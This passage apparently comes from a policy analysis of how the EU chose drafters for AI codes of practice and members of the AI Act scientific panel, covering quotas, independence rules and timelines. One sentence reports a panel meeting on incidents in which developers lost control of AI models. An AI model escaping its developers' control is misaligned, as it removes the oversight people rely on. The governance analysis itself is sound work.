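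The process was also smaller. It had two working groups instead of four, each with one chair and two vice-chairs, and the public consultation drew 187 written submissions, fewer than half as many as in 2024. The AI Office commissioned expert studies that the drafters could use. The Commission kept the interpretation of key definitions and exceptions for its own guidelines, so the six chairs and vice-chairs had fewer legal questions to settle.

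*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, says the six were selected for their expertise, experience and independence, "taking into account our geographical and gender diversity". Werner's summary of the call does not mention diversity, so applicants may again have had to guess that it would count.

The code lists only names and ranks. The posts and fields below reflect the six academics' university careers, and the nationalities are less certain.

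| Working group | Name and rank | Apparent nationality | University | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marking and detection | Kalina Bontcheva, Chair | Bulgarian | Sheffield | Language technology |
| 1, marking and detection | Dino Pedreschi, Vice-Chair | Italian | Pisa | Computer science |
| 1, marking and detection | Christian Riess, Vice-Chair | German | Erlangen-Nürnberg | Image forensics |
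| 2, labelling | Anja Bechmann, Chair | Danish | Aarhus | Media studies |
| 2, labelling | Giovanni De Gregorio, Vice-Chair | Italian | Católica, Lisbon | Law |
| 2, labelling | Madalina Botan, Vice-Chair | Romanian | SNSPA, Bucharest | Media and communication |

By this count, all six are EU nationals, from five member states, and five of them work in the EU. The 2024 group had smaller shares of both EU nationals and people working in the EU. Two of the six are from newer member states, Bulgaria and Romania, while nobody in the 2024 group was from a newer member state. Marking images and text is an established research subject at many European universities, so the AI Office probably had more candidates in Europe for this work than for work on the risks of the most capable models.

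Three of the six experts are women, including both chairs. Three work in computer science, two in media research and one in law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice*, when the names came out, that this split follows the subject of each group. The technical group lacks a lawyer, as did the groups on systemic risk.

The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026, about a week after its target, with the same six names on the cover. The General-Purpose AI Code was late, but it was also a larger task, which explains much of the difference. Finishing nearly on time is therefore weak evidence that the AI Office had chosen better drafters or managed them better.

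### The scientific panel and its binding rules

The scientific panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act, mainly against providers of general-purpose models. It can also alert the Office to a systemic risk on its own initiative. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's selection rules, so the European Commission could not adjust them while choosing members.

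In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, along with "proven scientific impact". Candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. One was the cybersecurity of model providers, in which the 2024 chairs apparently lacked expertise. The call was open for 90 days, more than three times as long as the call for chairs.

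**National quotas.** The panel has 60 seats. The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU member state and of each of the three non-EU countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It may make exceptions if a country has no suitable applicant or if the quota would leave important fields uncovered. People from these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

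Unlike nationality, gender matters only when two candidates are equally qualified, in which case the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender. Applicants can therefore tell in advance that nationality may outweigh a better record but gender will not. Candidates for chair in 2024 had no way of knowing how either would be weighed against their record.

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) attributed the quotas to the member states, which had to approve the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would have an expert ready for the work, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions. He wanted world-class specialists in advanced models and more people in their twenties and thirties. He thought the vice-chairs of the General-Purpose AI Code had shown the value of such people by putting in "countless hours".

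A member may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one. The regulation limits this ban to ties "which could affect their independence", but the call left that phrase out and applied the ban from the date of application. Taken literally, the call's version would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so the Commission must have applied it less strictly.

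The declaration form settles several questions that the 2024 call had left open:

- It covers the past five years of jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, and seats on decision-making bodies.
- It asks about research support to the candidate or the candidate's institution, including support in kind, which should cover free computing time.
- It asks about current investments above a fixed amount.
- It defines close family as spouse, children and parents.

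The Commission rejects applicants who leave the form incomplete. But declaring an interest does not automatically exclude a candidate, and the Commission can take a member's interests into account when it assigns each task. Zenner argued for some tolerance because many of the best researchers have had grants or testing contracts from industry. He thought such ties were acceptable if enough other members had none.

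The Commission pays members only when it appoints them as rapporteur (lead author) or contributor for a task that the AI Office has requested. It also reimburses travel. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative get no fee, even though the body's job includes warning about risks that the office has missed.

### The panel today

The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, nearly a year after opening the call and more than eight months after the application deadline.

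According to the European Commission's list, the panel has 47 EU nationals from all 27 member states, one Icelander, one Norwegian and 11 people from elsewhere. The four-fifths rule required at least 48 people from the EU and the three EEA countries, and the panel has 49. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three members, the maximum. The Commission found someone from every member state, despite Zenner's advice to use the exceptions where necessary. He had reported hundreds of applicants, but without their records outsiders can't tell whether the quotas kept any stronger candidates off the panel.

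The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends both by simple majority and the Commission appoints them. None of the codes gave experts a similar say in choosing their leaders.

Four of the thirteen chairs from 2024 are on the panel: Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interests, which cover the previous five years, so the four chairs' declarations should span the whole period in which they were drafting the Code. Readers can check them for past jobs, grants and advisory posts that the AI Office did not make public at the time. Past shareholdings will not appear, since members have to declare only current ones. Four people who drafted the Code also now advise the office that enforces the duties behind it, and although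 they know the text very well, they may be slow to see its faults.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of AI models, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

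### Applying the panel's quotas to thirteen people

Suppose the panel's rules had applied to the thirteen chairs of 2024.

The limit of three nationals per country would have been easy to meet, since thirteen people need to come from only five countries and the AI Office's appointees came from nine. The one difficulty is Daniel Privitera's dual nationality, which could put Germany over the limit. However, the limit is much looser for a small group, because three people are 23% of a team of thirteen, compared with 5% of a panel of 60. A 5% limit on a team of thirteen would allow less than one person per country.

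Under the four-fifths rule, at least 11 of the 13 members (four-fifths is 10.4) would have had to come from the EU or the three EEA countries. 10 did, so the AI Office would have had to replace one of Bengio, Nitarshan Rajkumar or Rishi Bommasani with someone from those countries.

A group of thirteen is too small to include one person from each of the 27 member states. At least 14 states would have nobody, or 16 if two places went to people from outside, as the four-fifths rule allows. The smallest group that meets the minimum has 27 members, or 30 with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Adding the three non-Europeans of 2024 brings it to 33.

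A group of 33 could advise, but it would struggle to write a document together. It contains 528 pairs of people who may need to settle a disagreement, compared with 78 in a group of thirteen. The rules' exceptions would not help much, because they are for countries without a suitable candidate and fields that would otherwise go uncovered, not for a shortage of seats. A team of thirteen would need exceptions for more than half of the member states, so there would not really be a quota.

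Quotas also make it harder to choose subject experts when there are few seats. Under a quota of one person per member state, the AI Office would have had to fill its last seat with someone from the 15 states still unrepresented who was also, for example, a copyright lawyer. A panel of 60 has many other seats that could cover a missing field.

The panel avoids this problem when it drafts documents. For each task, the Commission may appoint one rapporteur and two contributors based on their expertise, availability, possible conflicts and security concerns. Member states are guaranteed places on the panel, but no national quota applies to these teams of three, so the Commission can match writers to the subject. The AI Office could staff a future drafting team in the same way, but it would first need a pool with the right skills, and the present panel has few copyright specialists.

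### The four designs side by side

| | Disinformation code, 2022 | General-Purpose AI Code, 2024 | Labelling code, 2025 | Scientific panel, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | No open call known | Academics and independent experts | Academics and independent experts | Experts with a doctorate or equivalent experience |
| Who chose | Signatories, under pressure from the Commission | AI Office | AI Office | Commission |
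| Criteria | None known | Expertise, ability, independence; later also geography and gender | Expertise, experience, independence, geography and gender, by the chairs' account | Expertise in one of eight areas, independence, impartiality, diligence |
| Independence rule | None known | No interest that could affect independence | Independent expert; may not also be a participant | No job or contract with an AI provider; five-year declaration, published |
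| Quotas | None | None | None known | One to three per EU or EEA country; four-fifths from those countries |
| Pay | Contract with the signatories; amount unknown | None | None | For tasks the AI Office requests |
| Size | One academic and a consultancy | 13 | 6 | 60 |
| Role | Broker between signatories | Write the code | Write the code | Advise on enforcement and raise alerts |
| Time from deadline to names | Not applicable | 36 days | 27 days | Over eight months |

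The companies supported the disinformation code early because they had negotiated every promise in it. The Commission also needed few resources to find the broker. But the public got a text that no signatory had strongly opposed, brokered by someone who depended on the signatories for his contract.

The 2024 design took drafting away from the companies. It let the AI Office recruit quickly from anywhere in the world and match people to subjects, but outsiders had to trust the office's judgement on both merit and conflicts of interest. The labelling code kept that weakness, but it also separated chairs from participants, which was a real improvement with almost no downside. However, each group had only three people, which left little room for a second opinion within a field, and one resignation would have removed a third of a section's authors.

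The panel is the only one of the four whose members' interests the public can routinely check, and the only one with a reserve list for replacing members who leave. Its selection procedure was slow, mostly because of the long application period and the months spent choosing members. If the AI Office had used that procedure for the Code, starting from the same call on 30 July 2024, it would have named the chairs around the middle of July 2025, a few days after the actual chairs finished their work. Requiring a published declaration form or banning current contracts would have added very little time.
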